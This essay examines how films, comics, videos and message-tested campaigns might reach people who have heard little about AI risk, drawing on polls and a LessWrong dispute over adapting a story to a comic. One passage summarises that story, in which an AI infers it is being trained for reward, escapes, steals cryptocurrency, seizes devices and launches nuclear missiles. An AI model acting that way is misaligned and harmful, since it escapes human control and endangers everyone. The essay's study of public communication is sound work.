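# Using entertainment to reach people whom AI safety communication misses

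## Who has heard about AI risk and who has not

AI safety is the research, policy work and advocacy meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm. The worst case is existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. The usual argument is that companies may build systems more capable than people before anyone knows how to make those systems reliably do what people want. Advocates have mostly made this argument in technical essays, internet forums and long podcasts, whose audiences have now heard it many times. Some have turned to films, drama, videos and popular creators, hoping to reach everyone else. They disagree about whether reaching these people is worth the effort, but it helps to know first who they are and how much they already worry.

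### Who has heard little

Almost every American adult has heard of AI. In February 2026, 96% had heard or read at least a little about it, and the share who had heard "a lot" had grown from 26% in 2022 to 48% (Pew Research Center, 2026). But Pew offered only three answers (a lot, a little, nothing at all), so "a little" could include both someone who once saw a headline and someone who reads about AI most weeks.

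The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 US adults, conducted from 16 June to 19 July 2026, that used a finer scale of five answers. Nineteen percent chose "a little" and 5% "nothing at all", so 24% had heard little or nothing. That share was 47% among people who had not used AI in the past month, 31% among those aged 65 and over, and 11% among those under 30.

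| Group | Heard little or nothing about AI | Expect its impact on the US over ten years to be negative | Expect it to be positive | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 24% | 39% | 18% | 8% |
| Non-users (past month) | 47% | 54% | 9% | 15% |
| Light users | 24% | 40% | 14% | 7% |
| Heavy users | 9% | 29% | 29% | 5% |
| Aged 18–29 | 11% | 47% | 11% | 9% |
| Aged 30–49 | 21% | 42% | 21% | 6% |
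| Aged 50–64 | 30% | 40% | 14% | 7% |
| Aged 65 and over | 31% | 30% | 21% | 12% |

Older people who don't use AI are only some of those who have heard little about AI risk. Non-users of all ages are about a fifth of adults and make up roughly four in ten of the people who have heard little. Light users, who had used AI at most a few times in the past month, make up a slightly larger share. A campaign aimed only at non-users would therefore miss more than half of the people who have heard little.

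These numbers are approximate. The sample had only 253 non-users, so figures for that group could be off by about eight percentage points either way. People are also inconsistent about how much they say they have heard. The Annenberg Public Policy Center had asked nearly all of its respondents the same question in the spring, and the correlation between their spring and summer answers was 0.56, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to the others.

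### Hearing little is not the same as worrying little

Among people who don't use AI, 54% think its impact on the country will be negative, compared with 29% of heavy users. Non-users are also a little more likely to think the government has done too little to regulate AI (71% against 63%). So many people outside the usual audience are already worried about AI.

People who have heard less are not always more negative. The over-65s have heard less than the under-30s but are less negative (30% against 47%). Annenberg also did not report how people who had heard little answered the question about impact, so the argument from non-users is indirect.

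More direct evidence comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 US adults in March that broke down answers by how much people felt they knew about AI. Of those who felt they knew "hardly anything", 61% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 54% of those who felt they knew "a great deal". But only 31% of the first group were "very concerned" about AI, compared with 50% of the second. The groups differed even more on whether the people leading AI development represent their interests. Among those who felt they knew a great deal, 64% said no. Among those who felt they knew hardly anything, 29% said no and 69% said they did not know enough to tell. People who know little about AI seem to have a general expectation that it will do harm, but without strong concern or anyone in particular to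 blame.

People without a degree are about as likely as graduates to think AI is risky for society, although long essays are mostly written for graduates. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and asked how risky AI would be for society. The share who chose one of the top two answers was 48% among people with a high-school education or less, 49% among those with some college and 48% among those with a four-year degree. Graduates were more likely to think AI would be highly beneficial for society (28%, compared with 21% of the least educated group).

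The divide looked widest between income groups. In April 2025, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 25% of people in households earning under $50,000 a year knew hardly anything about AI, compared with 4% in households earning over $200,000. The poorer group was also twice as likely as the richer group to expect AI to do more harm than good in daily life. Eleven months later, the gap had narrowed.

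| Household income | Expect more harm than good, April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 59% | 60% |
| $50,000–$100,000 | 46% | 55% |
| $100,000–$200,000 | 37% | 55% |
| Over $200,000 | 30% | 41% |
| All adults | 44% | 55% |

Nearly all of the change in opinion was among people with incomes above $50,000. Most poorer Americans already believed in 2025 that AI might hurt them, so a warning that year would have told most of them nothing new. Opinion also shifted among people who felt they knew a great deal about AI. The share of them who expected more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 54% a year later, though each year's group had only about 200 people.

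Concern about AI does not simply rise as people hear more about it. Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, reported that 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026. That share had jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, but it was no higher in 2026, even though the share who had heard a lot about AI rose from 33% to 48% between 2023 and 2026. Quinnipiac's question about harm in daily life did show an increase during part of that period, which may only mean that the two questions measure different things. Some of Quinnipiac's increase also came from people who had offered no opinion in 2025 and had one by 2026.

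### Hearing about AI is not hearing about extinction

Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, and about one in ten people mentioned robots or science fiction. Someone can hear about AI every day, at work and from their children, without ever hearing the claim that it might end humanity.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tracks public awareness of existential risks, has tried to measure how many people have heard of AI risk. It asked Americans to list the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years, and counted anyone who wrote AI, robots or computers as aware. The question didn't mention AI, so respondents had to think of it themselves. Otto, who reported the results for the Observatory, puts the share counted as aware at 7% in December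 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest wave. That wave has no exact date, but the post reporting it was online by 6 February 2026.

The Observatory used small samples of 300 US adults fluent in English, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. With samples of that size, the rise from 12% to 15% could easily be chance. The rise from 15% to 24% is harder to attribute to chance, and the whole rise from 7% is harder still. People who answer online surveys for money probably see more about AI than the average American, so the true figure may well be lower than 24%. Otto calls the method rough, says that some participants did not take the questions seriously, and puts more weight on the upward trend than on the 24%, which seems right.

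By contrast, polls from the autumn of 2026 found widespread concern about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported the same month that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people. Ortutay and Sanders' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), written for the Associated Press, described a late September poll of 2,140 adults. In that poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important that the government keep it under human control.

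Some of the gap between 24% and 73% may be real change, since warnings about rogue AI agents had been in the news shortly before Quinnipiac's September poll. But much of it probably comes from differences in the questions. A person who has never connected AI with extinction can still say "somewhat concerned" when an interviewer makes the connection, and 35% gave that answer. Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing harm by themselves. More people chose humans using AI (52%) than AI agents acting by themselves (33%), which is the scenario at the centre of AI safety.

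Concern, meaning how likely or how bad a person thinks a risk is, also differs from salience, which is how high the person ranks an issue among the others they care about. A voter may tell a pollster that extinction from AI is very concerning and then choose a candidate based on rents. The autumn figures measure concern. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, is a good example of how concern and salience can coexist. Theusch worried mainly about losing work to self-driving trucks. Theusch also mentioned the film *Terminator* as something people relate to, and then said there was nothing a truck driver could do to control any of it.

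The averages also hide a political split. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were worried about this in 2023. The figure has since risen to 61% among liberals and is 44% among conservatives. Conservatives may not have heard the case for concern, or they may have heard it and not been persuaded. A poll of this kind cannot show which explanation is right, which is one reason researchers have sorted the public into audience segments, groups of people who give similar answers, and tried different messages on each.

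### Why the material does not reach them

The standard introductions to existential risk from AI are long, and nearly all of the early ones are in English. They assume a reader who is happy to spend an hour on an argument, and they rely on terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with quite different goals would tend to seek the same means, like money and computing power. The idea isn't especially hard, but a reader who meets the phrase in the first paragraph, with no story or person attached to it, has little reason to keep reading.

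Otto's post about how few Americans think of AI as an extinction risk appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many readers have known the argument for years. The forum is a sensible place to report to colleagues, but advocates also publish much of their material for newcomers on sites like it, which newcomers do not visit.

Even on a platform that everybody uses, people tend to pick media that fit their existing interests and views, a tendency called selective exposure. Someone who watches football highlights and cooking videos in the evening will not go looking for a three-hour interview about machine learning, however good it is. Recommendation algorithms strengthen this tendency because they suggest videos based partly on what the viewer and others with similar histories have watched. A channel about AI risk can therefore gain subscribers for years and still reach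 mainly people who like videos about AI.

Entertainment can expose people to AI risk when they aren't looking for the subject. They may pick a drama for its actors or plot, or hear a joke about AI from a comedian they already follow. This advantage shrinks when a film's title and trailer show that it is about the dangers of AI, because people can then choose or avoid it based on the subject, as they do with essays.

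Selective exposure also makes a lot of evidence hard to interpret. Heavy users of AI have heard far more about it than non-users and are far less negative. But people who like the technology use it more and read more about it, and those who dislike it stay away, so the difference doesn't show that hearing about AI makes people less negative. Comparing people who chose to watch a film about AI risk with people who did not has the same problem.

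### How to tell whether a film changed anyone's mind

The cheapest way to deal with the differences between viewers and non-viewers is a before-and-after study, which has no comparison group and instead compares each person's answers before and after they see something. Such a study cannot separate the effect of what they saw from the effects of anything else that happened in between.

In Annenberg's surveys, the share of US adults who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61% between the spring and summer of 2026. Opposition rose just as much among the 1,241 people interviewed both times, so the change did not come from different people answering. If a studio had released a documentary about data centres in May and surveyed its viewers in March and again in July, it might have found a twelve-point rise and credited the film, even though opposition rose that much nationally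 without it.

A randomised experiment avoids this by choosing at random who sees something, so that researchers can attribute later differences to it. Suppose 1,000 people sign up, and a computer picks 500 to watch a ten-minute drama about an AI system that deceives its makers, while the other 500 watch ten minutes about otters. Afterwards, 45% of the first group and 38% of the second say they are very concerned about AI. Both groups had the same news and roughly the same mix of enthusiasts and sceptics, so the seven-point difference is an estimate of the drama's effect. With groups of this size, that difference is only just larger than chance could plausibly produce.

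Studies that use random assignment can still suffer from demand effects, in which respondents change their answers because they guess what the researcher hopes to find. A person who has just watched a sinister AI lie to its makers can easily guess which answer the researcher wants to "How concerned are you about AI?" Someone who has watched the film about otters has much less basis for guessing. Researchers can place the question among others on different subjects, or ask it weeks later in a survey that seems unrelated, but many don't. Before-and-after studies are even more vulnerable, because respondents see the same question both before and after the film.

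Four questions follow from all this, and they apply to any film, video or campaign whose makers say that it worked.

1. Whom did it reach? A million views from people who follow AI news and a million from people who had heard little are different achievements, and a view count cannot distinguish them.

2. What did anyone measure? Views are evidence of reach, changed survey answers are evidence of persuasion, and calls to a legislator are evidence of action. The choice of survey question matters as well: in the months when opposition to data centres jumped, the share of Americans who expected AI's overall impact to be negative did not rise at all.

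3. Compared with what? The best answer is a group that chance kept away from the film. The same viewers' earlier answers are a weaker comparison, and many campaigns have none.

4. How long did it last? Asking people as the credits roll is easy, and it catches them when the story is freshest. Finding them again after a month costs money, and some will not reply. If nobody went back to ask, then nobody knows.

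## A proposed graphic novel and the dispute over whom to reach

On 10 May 2022, a user of LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the early argument about AI risk took place, suggested turning a short story about an AI takeover into a comic. The post, *AI safety should be made more accessible using non text-based media* (Massimog, 2022), drew little attention. It received 2 points and four comments, while an announcement of the site's new dark mode two hours earlier received 143 points. Massimog and the commenters disagreed about whether it is worth trying to reach people who have never heard of AI safety, a question that still divides advocates.

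### The case for a comic

Massimog complained that virtually all the best introductions to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people want, were text. Many people never read anything longer than a short article, and most who read long non-fiction won't pick up something that looks dry and technical. People can't choose a career in a field they have never heard of, and those who had heard of AI safety could see that a career in climate science carried more prestige.

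The post relied heavily on a comparison with climate change. A quick search had found plenty of non-text material on the climate for a general audience, but only a little on AI safety, all of it in some way ill-suited to reaching many people. Massimog thought fiction had probably hurt the field's credibility, because it was full of sentient machines but rarely gave a realistic account of one gaining power. *Alignment is hard communicating that is harder*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, made a similar comparison about news, claiming that journalists were comfortable discussing climate change, wars and pandemics but never discussed AI safety. That claim is out of date, since national news organisations now poll the public on whether AI will harm people.

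These comparisons measure only how much material existed. Researchers have had to study film by film whether the climate material changed anyone's mind.

The claim about text was also slightly too strong, since the blogger Tim Urban's introduction to AI risk, online since 2015, was full of drawings. *All images from the WaitButWhy sequence on AI* collects them and argues that they explain the core ideas almost by themselves. Urban's text runs to more than 22,000 words, and the person who collected the drawings wondered whether twice as many could have cut the reading time from two hours to two minutes.

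For the comic, Massimog chose Gwern's story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*. In it, Gwern tries to imagine a "hard takeoff", a jump from ordinary to overwhelming ability within days, using only known kinds of machine learning. A researcher at a fictional company starts a routine training run and goes out to the bars. Overnight the program, HQU, works out that it is being trained to earn a reward. It has read an old web page about Clippy, an evil AI that makes paperclips, and notices that its own situation is similar. If it were Clippy, seizing control of its own computers would bring an enormous reward, so even a tiny chance of being Clippy starts to shift its choices. It escapes through a badly coded website, steals cryptocurrency to rent computing power and takes over a billion devices. About a month in, it launches the world's remaining nuclear missiles.

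Massimog wanted to interrupt this plot with short illustrated explanations of the ideas behind it. Readers who didn't follow them all would at least see that each step towards disaster was a known way for things to go wrong. Massimog did not expect a comic to make AI safety mainstream, but thought a worried person could hand it to a friend and that it might even make money. Massimog was not an illustrator and did not know who held the rights.

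*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* would have been hard to turn into a graphic novel. In the story's LessWrong comments, one reader who knew most of the ideas and many of the papers behind them had read the opening several times and still couldn't work out how HQU was built. Another called the story's links a "Gish gallop", a debating trick that buries an opponent under more claims than anyone can check. Others defended the links because they supported the steps of a single argument. A comic could drop most of the links and keep the researcher, who oversleeps, loses money on the cryptocurrency that the escaped program is draining, and is delighted to have a paper accepted. But the argument depends on the moment when HQU begins to suspect that it is Clippy, which happens inside a calculation at three in the morning with nobody watching. An artist would have to show that moment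 without simply giving the program an evil face.

### What people made instead

Nobody seems to have made the comic. Gwern's page for the story has an audio version from October 2022, a little over an hour long, but no illustrated one.

The closest existing work in form is *Dream Machine*, a 160-page graphic novel from August 2024 by the Indian artist Appupen and the French AI researcher Laurent Daudet. Its hero, Hugo, runs a start-up that builds language models and gets a lucrative offer from one of the world's biggest corporations. In a review, Mittra (2025) found the book educational and engaging. A reviewer for the magazine Strange Horizons thought it would be thorough and informative for a newcomer but complained that it contained no real opinion on how to move forward. That is a serious gap for an advocate, because readers convinced by the book still won't know from it what to do next.

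Illustrated explanations of AI safety exist, but without Gwern's plot. *AI Safety for Fleshy Humans* (2024) is an online guide that Nicky Case made with Hack Club, a network of coding clubs for teenagers. Case had already made popular explainers and small games about other subjects. In *Readable and informative AI safety guide* (2024), FlowingData, a blog about charts and statistics, mentioned the comics and recommended the guide to readers who had not gone looking for AI safety.

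Video has grown much faster than comics. *What's going on in video in AI Safety these days?* lists documentaries, short clips, a YouTube channel with two full-time staff and a campaign group that supports established creators. A shortage of non-text material is no longer the main problem, but it is less clear whether the material reaches new people. On Manifund, a site where people pitch projects to donors, an applicant seeking $50,000 to make videos for Generation Z has since complained that the field's messages stay in niche channels such as LessWrong.

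### The objections

One commenter saw climate change as a warning about public attention. Most people, the commenter wrote, don't understand the risks of climate change and treat it as a sign of party loyalty. The commenter said the Obama administration had managed to regulate mercury pollution largely outside public debate, but had done poorly on carbon dioxide, which everyone was arguing about. Massimog called this a good point but answered that mercury is much easier to understand than future AI. Massimog conceded that climate change might have been a bad example, but still predicted that issues with far more attention tend to get far more money, talent and political support, and that this helps on balance. Massimog wasn't certain of this and wanted to see data.

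The mercury example is weaker than it looks because cutting carbon dioxide costs more people more money. Much of the mercury came from several hundred power plants, which could fit filters, whereas almost everything that burns fossil fuel gives off carbon dioxide. The difference in cost alone could explain both the public fight over carbon dioxide and the poor results in cutting it. It is also too late to keep AI out of politics. Liberals are already much more likely than conservatives to worry that AI will end humanity, and Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, points to Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon as a sign that safety now depends on policymakers. Advocates can still avoid making the political split worse with their own films and comics.

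The same commenter worried about newcomers who care mainly about status and might distract a small field from its actual problems. Massimog replied that status is only part of the motive for many useful people, including some whose families want them in a respectable job, some politicians, and some researchers who use prestige to decide which fields deserve a closer look. A later LessWrong comment, in *phib's Shortform*, complained that people seeking power had moved in and changed the story once AI became mainstream. That may well be right, but such people would have found AI without a comic, because they go where the money and influence are.

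The harshest objection was about ability. The commenter suggested that people whose intellectual lives would never lead them to hear of AI safety might well do the field more harm than good by joining it. Massimog did not expect such people to contribute directly, but wanted to cast a wider net that would also catch a few people who could. Massimog made an exception for children, who know of few careers and may have great potential, and added that some capable adults had heard of AI safety but ignored it because it was obscure.

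This conceded too much. Both sides took "useful" to mean "able to do research", but people who never write a paper on alignment can still vote, join a union or run a ministry.

### What different audiences could do

Both sides had future researchers in mind as the audience. There are few of them, and they take years to train. A child who was twelve when the post appeared might finish a first degree in about 2032. Anyone who expects the decisive years to come before then should give the exception for children less weight than Massimog did.

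The field also lacks people with other skills, such as lawyers, organisers and film-makers. Martin Percy, a London-based director who makes interactive films, has proposed videos that record what viewers learn, so makers can measure more than views. He thinks the main obstacle is that most creators and funders have no experience of interactive video. Advocates are more likely to get ideas like this if they reach people who already do such work.

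Officials and the people who advise them can change rules directly. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, reports that the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in just over a year, and that 112 had backed its campaign on superintelligence and binding regulation. Lawmakers who accept a briefing are probably more open to the subject than those who don't, and backing a campaign is not the same as passing a law. Still, their support is a public act by people who vote on legislation, and most videos have no comparable result to point to. ControlAI reached these lawmakers with cold emails, so entertainment may not be necessary for reaching officials.

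Individual voters have less power, but there are many more of them. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for a broad coalition that turns people's anxiety and anger about AI into political action. Hedged demands, such as asking chief executives to pause if everyone else does, can rally only a limited number of people. Most Americans already say they are concerned about AI, so a film for voters would have to raise the issue's salience more than people's concern.

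Parents and workers can act in their own schools and workplaces. A truck drivers' union can bargain over self-driving trucks, and parents can question what software a school buys. But these people are mainly worried about their jobs or their children, and the measures they want may do little to reduce the risk of extinction. Some advocates fear that such allies will pull the movement towards policies that slow AI in useless or harmful ways. Advocates therefore have reason to be careful about which demands they share with these groups, but little reason to leave them uninformed.

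### Putting numbers on an audience

One way to compare audiences is to ask what a single viewer is worth:

value of a viewer = chance they are not already reached × chance they are moved × value of what they then do

Suppose an advocate can pay for either an animated film for the general public or an equally expensive set of briefings for legislative advisers. Every number below is invented, and the unit of value is one letter from a voter to a legislator.

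| | Film for the public | Briefings for advisers |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Not already reached by other material | 80% | 50% |
| Moved, among those | 2% | 10% |
| People newly moved | 16,000 | 100 |
| Value of what each then does | 1 letter | 100 letters |
| Total value | 16,000 letters | 10,000 letters |

The film comes out ahead only because an adviser's action is counted as worth 100 letters. At 160 letters the two are equal, and at 1,000 the briefings are worth about six times as much as the film. The share of the audience not already reached matters much less. If only a quarter of the advisers were new to the subject, the break-even point would rise from 160 letters to 320. A reasonable person could value an adviser's action at ten letters or ten thousand, so in practice the result depends on this guess. People who estimate the cost-effectiveness of videos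 face the same difficulty when they give some audiences more weight than others.

The chance that the film moves a viewer could also settle the dispute, if it is very low. If the film moved one viewer in a thousand instead of one in fifty, an adviser would need to be worth only eight letters for the briefings to match it. An experiment can measure that chance, but nobody has a good way to measure how many letters an adviser is worth.

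The same calculation can include Massimog's argument for a wider net. Suppose one viewer in 10,000 could become a good safety researcher. The film then reaches 100 such people, 80 of them new to the subject, and moves 1.6. If a researcher is worth 10,000 letters, those 1.6 people add the equivalent of another 16,000 letters and double the film's value. But an advocate who could find those 100 people directly, say through university mathematics departments, would do better to talk to them. Reaching a broad audience makes sense for people nobody knows how to find, which is probably why Massimog kept children as an exception.

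The commenter who thought newcomers might do harm was in effect treating the last factor as negative. If that is right, a bigger audience makes things worse, and improving the film will not help. In an exchange about the risks of public advocacy in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, one participant agreed that the risks exist but said the argument would be just as strong with the optimism and pessimism swapped. Quiet technical work can fail too. For an audience of voters, a negative value seems hard to justify in general, since many of them already want the government to keep AI under control. It is more plausible for a particular message, such as one that ties AI safety to a single party.

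The sum also wrongly gives every letter the same value wherever it is sent. If all the viewers were American, 16,000 letters spread evenly over the 435 House districts would come to about 37 for each member, which an office could easily ignore. If the same letters went to only ten members, each would receive 1,600. An adviser who has just been briefed will also find it easier to raise the subject with a legislator whose voters have been writing about it. This is a good argument for reaching both the public and people in government, as ControlAI does with its public advertisements and its emails to politicians.

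## Surveys that test which messages move which groups

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that uses media to build public concern about AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. It wanted to find groups who worried about AI and were likely to act on that worry. That October, a second survey tested eighteen messages on 1,063 Americans. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports on both surveys and concludes that campaigns should start with jobs and children, because warnings about extinction have not mobilised the public.

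The five-country survey was the foundation's own. The foundation wrote the paper with Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. It has some interest in the result because it exists to raise public awareness and the paper concludes that public campaigns are necessary.

### How the survey sorted people

The analysts grouped people who gave similar answers to fifteen questions. Each question showed two opposing statements, and respondents moved a slider towards the one they agreed with more. Some of the questions overlapped, which could have skewed the groups. If five of the fifteen had been about taking part in politics, for example, political activity would have counted five times and dominated the grouping. The analysts therefore used principal component analysis, which combines answers that tend to go together into a smaller number of separate scores.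 The first three scores captured 49% of the variation in the answers.

Each respondent can then be pictured as a dot, with people who answered alike close together. A Gaussian mixture model describes the dots as a set of overlapping blobs, which can differ in size and shape. It starts from a rough guess and works out how likely each dot is to belong to each blob. Then it redraws the blobs to fit those likelihoods, and repeats both steps until little changes. More blobs always fit the dots better, so the analysts used a formula that penalises each extra one, and settled on twenty. They assigned each respondent to the most likely blob, so someone with a 40% chance of belonging to one and a 35% chance of belonging to another counted entirely as a member of the first.

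The segments are less distinct than their names suggest. Dividing 10,000 people into twenty segments leaves about 500 in each, or 100 per country, which is too few to say much about a segment in Germany alone. A program like this will also find groups even when people's opinions differ only gradually. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, based on a YouGov survey in partnership with the Minderoo Foundation, sorted people into six "mindsets", but the *UK Compass* describes British views on AI as broadly consistent across demographic groups. If that is right, an advocate in Britain may gain less from tailoring messages than the number of segments suggests.

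### The easiest people to mobilise

The Seismic Foundation singled out five of its twenty segments because their members were more willing to take civic action and either worried more about some aspect of AI or felt their jobs were more exposed to it. Its *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) calls them Tech-Positive Urbanites, Globalist Guardians, Anxious Alarmists, Diverse Dreamers and Stressed Strivers. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with two of these segments, and rename the Globalist Guardians "World Guardians".

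| | Tech-Positive Urbanites | World Guardians |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated number in the five countries | 20.2 million | 31.2 million |
| Background | Highly educated, mostly in mid-level white-collar jobs | More affluent, slightly older, socially progressive |
| News | Prefer international sources | Prefer national and local television |
| Civic action | Protest much more than average | Vote and sign petitions |
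| Main worries about AI | Their own jobs and finances | Future generations, war, politics and existing social problems |

Together they make up roughly one adult in nine. Tech-Positive Urbanites use AI a lot and are more willing than most people to let it manage their money or mentor their children. They are also twice as likely as the average respondent to say that AI could soon do almost everything in their job. World Guardians feel more secure in their jobs, but 60% think there is too little regulation of AI, the highest share in any segment.

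These people are easy to mobilise partly because they are easy to reach. They follow the news, and Trippenbach and colleagues list awareness of AI among the reasons for choosing them. The Annenberg survey also found few heavy AI users who had heard little about the subject. An advocate who wants petition signatures next month could sensibly start with Tech-Positive Urbanites, but they are the wrong audience for someone trying to reach people who have never heard the case for AI safety. The World Guardians are a more promising audience for a television drama, since they already watch television news, but they too are already paying attention.

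### Why start with something other than AI

Respondents to the five-country survey ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. But 60% were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that most people see AI as part of a wider set of changes that make life less secure, rather than as a separate issue. Poorer people, who have less trust in institutions, are more worried about AI. Campaigns could therefore make AI more salient by linking it to problems that people already rank highly.

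AI's low ranking is partly out of date. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 8,559 Americans in January and found that AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance, but had risen more than any other over the previous year. By June, just over a third of the more than 18,000 people in a 15-country Public First poll named AI development among their top concerns for the next five years (GZERO Media, 2026). A question about the next five years probably leads more people to name AI than a question about today's problems would. Even so, advocates may now have less need than in 2025 to tie AI to issues people already care about.

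### Eighteen messages, four at a time

The message test covered six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each theme had three messages of similar length that used different tactics, such as stating a risk or telling a story. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Respondents answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling, a method called maximum difference scaling.

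Four messages in each of 15 questions make 60 showings per person. Spread over 18 messages, that means each person saw each message about 3.3 times, and the whole sample saw it about 3,540 times. The simplest way to turn the choices into a score is:

score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) ÷ times shown

If respondents picked a message as best 1,240 times and as worst 640 times, its score would be (1,240 − 640) ÷ 3,540, or about +0.17. A message with those two counts reversed would score −0.17, and one picked equally often as best and worst would score zero. Analysts often use a more elaborate model that accounts for which messages competed with each other, but its scores are also relative.

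Making people choose the best and worst messages separates the messages more clearly than asking for ratings from one to ten, because many respondents would give everything an eight. But respondents pick exactly one "best" and one "worst" in every question, so the scores of all 18 messages must average about zero. Some messages would have negative scores even if all of them were excellent.

Messages about jobs came first, those about children also did well, and those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Respondents were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst, and those about existential risk had the lowest average.

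Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could drag down the average. This happened with the mental health theme, where respondents disliked a line about an AI that was "a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". Without that line, the theme's average was about zero. The messages about children had the most consistent results, so their good average is less likely to depend on one unusually effective message.

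The themes also did better with some groups than with others.

| Group | What stood out |
|---|---|
| Aged 18–24 | Ranked existential risk fourth of six |
| Aged 25–34 | Responded strongly to inequality |
| Aged 35–44 | Paid more attention to mental health |
| Aged 65 and over | Responded most strongly to jobs and children, especially if they had adult children |
| Women | Responded more strongly to messages about children |
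| People without children | Ranked children second |
| Trump voters | Responded more than others to weapons of mass destruction, as did the oldest respondents |

The paper's abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", which is too strong. In the detailed results, the theme came last or second to last for most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. That age group probably had little more than 100 people, so the fourth place could be chance. Still, the youngest adults are an obvious audience for online video, and the test gives less reason to avoid existential risk with them than with older groups.

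The result for older people is more useful to advocates, because people over 65 are among the most likely to have heard little about AI and they responded well to the two leading themes. However, Trippenbach and colleagues did not report the message test by segment. They argue that Tech-Positive Urbanites and World Guardians are especially receptive to messages about everyday harms, but they base this on the worries those groups expressed in the five-country survey, not on a comparison of how they and other people responded to the eighteen messages.

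### Three explanations for last place

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why people don't respond to warnings about extinction. One comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and their existing worldview. On this theory, a person who reads that AI may kill everyone would dismiss the message to get rid of the fear.

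This explanation fits the results poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they did better than messages about existential risk. The children theme also involves death. People in the researchers' focus groups repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after conversations with chatbots.

Another proposed reason is that people underestimate exponential growth. If an AI ability doubled every six months, it would be 1,024 times as great after five years. Someone who assumed that every six months would add only as much as the first would expect it to be 11 times as great, and could reasonably think a dangerous system was a very long way off. People do make this mistake, but the message test did not measure it, so we cannot tell whether those who made it were the ones who rejected the extinction messages.

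The last explanation is that people engage more with things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues use the same idea to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, could succeed with an existential threat. Many people at the time remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. But people over 65 responded especially strongly to messages about jobs, though most of them have retired, and people without children ranked the children theme second. Both groups may have been thinking of grandchildren, nieces or neighbours, but in that case "personal reference" covers almost anyone a person cares about, and extinction would affect all of them.

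The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for these explanations in the case of AI. A simpler explanation is that many people find extinction from AI too implausible to call a legislator about, even if they tell pollsters it concerns them.

### A low rank is not the same as no effect

Suppose researchers could measure how many people sign a petition after reading each message. The percentages below are invented.

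| Message read | Signed, case A | Signed, case B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Jobs | 20% | 12% |
| Children | 18% | 11% |
| Extinction | 15% | 7% |

The ranking is the same in both cases. In case A the extinction message raises signatures by half, and in case B it discourages people from signing. The Seismic test cannot distinguish these cases, because it had no control group that read nothing and never counted real signatures. It also cannot show that the jobs messages worked. In a pilot study by Wilson, 100 Americans read short texts about catastrophic risks and 79% said their concern had increased, which at least suggests that a theme can rank last and still have an effect. That study also lacked such a control group and relied on people's own accounts of how they had changed.

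An average can also hide a minority who care a great deal. Suppose 1,000 people read a warning about extinction. Nine hundred think it the worst message they have seen, but 100 think it the best, and 20 of those call their representative. If a message about jobs mildly pleases all 1,000 but only 10 call, it will score much higher and produce half as many calls. Trippenbach and colleagues note that early warnings of mortal danger moved people in the AI safety community, and think such people are unusual. A campaign looking for volunteers or future researchers might want to reach more of them.

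The test also asked people to predict what would move them, and the focus groups give a reason to doubt their predictions about jobs. Participants cared deeply about their work but rarely connected it with political action. They often saw retraining or protecting their position as their own responsibility. So although jobs ranked first in the test, the theme may worry people more than it moves them to political action.

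The gap between the themes narrows when researchers ask about fines for specific harms. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that has opposed attempts to block state AI regulation. They asked separately about several cases in which an AI company might face major fines. Seventy percent of voters supported fines if an AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. Only 43% supported fines for giving a student incorrect study help, so voters were distinguishing between the cases.

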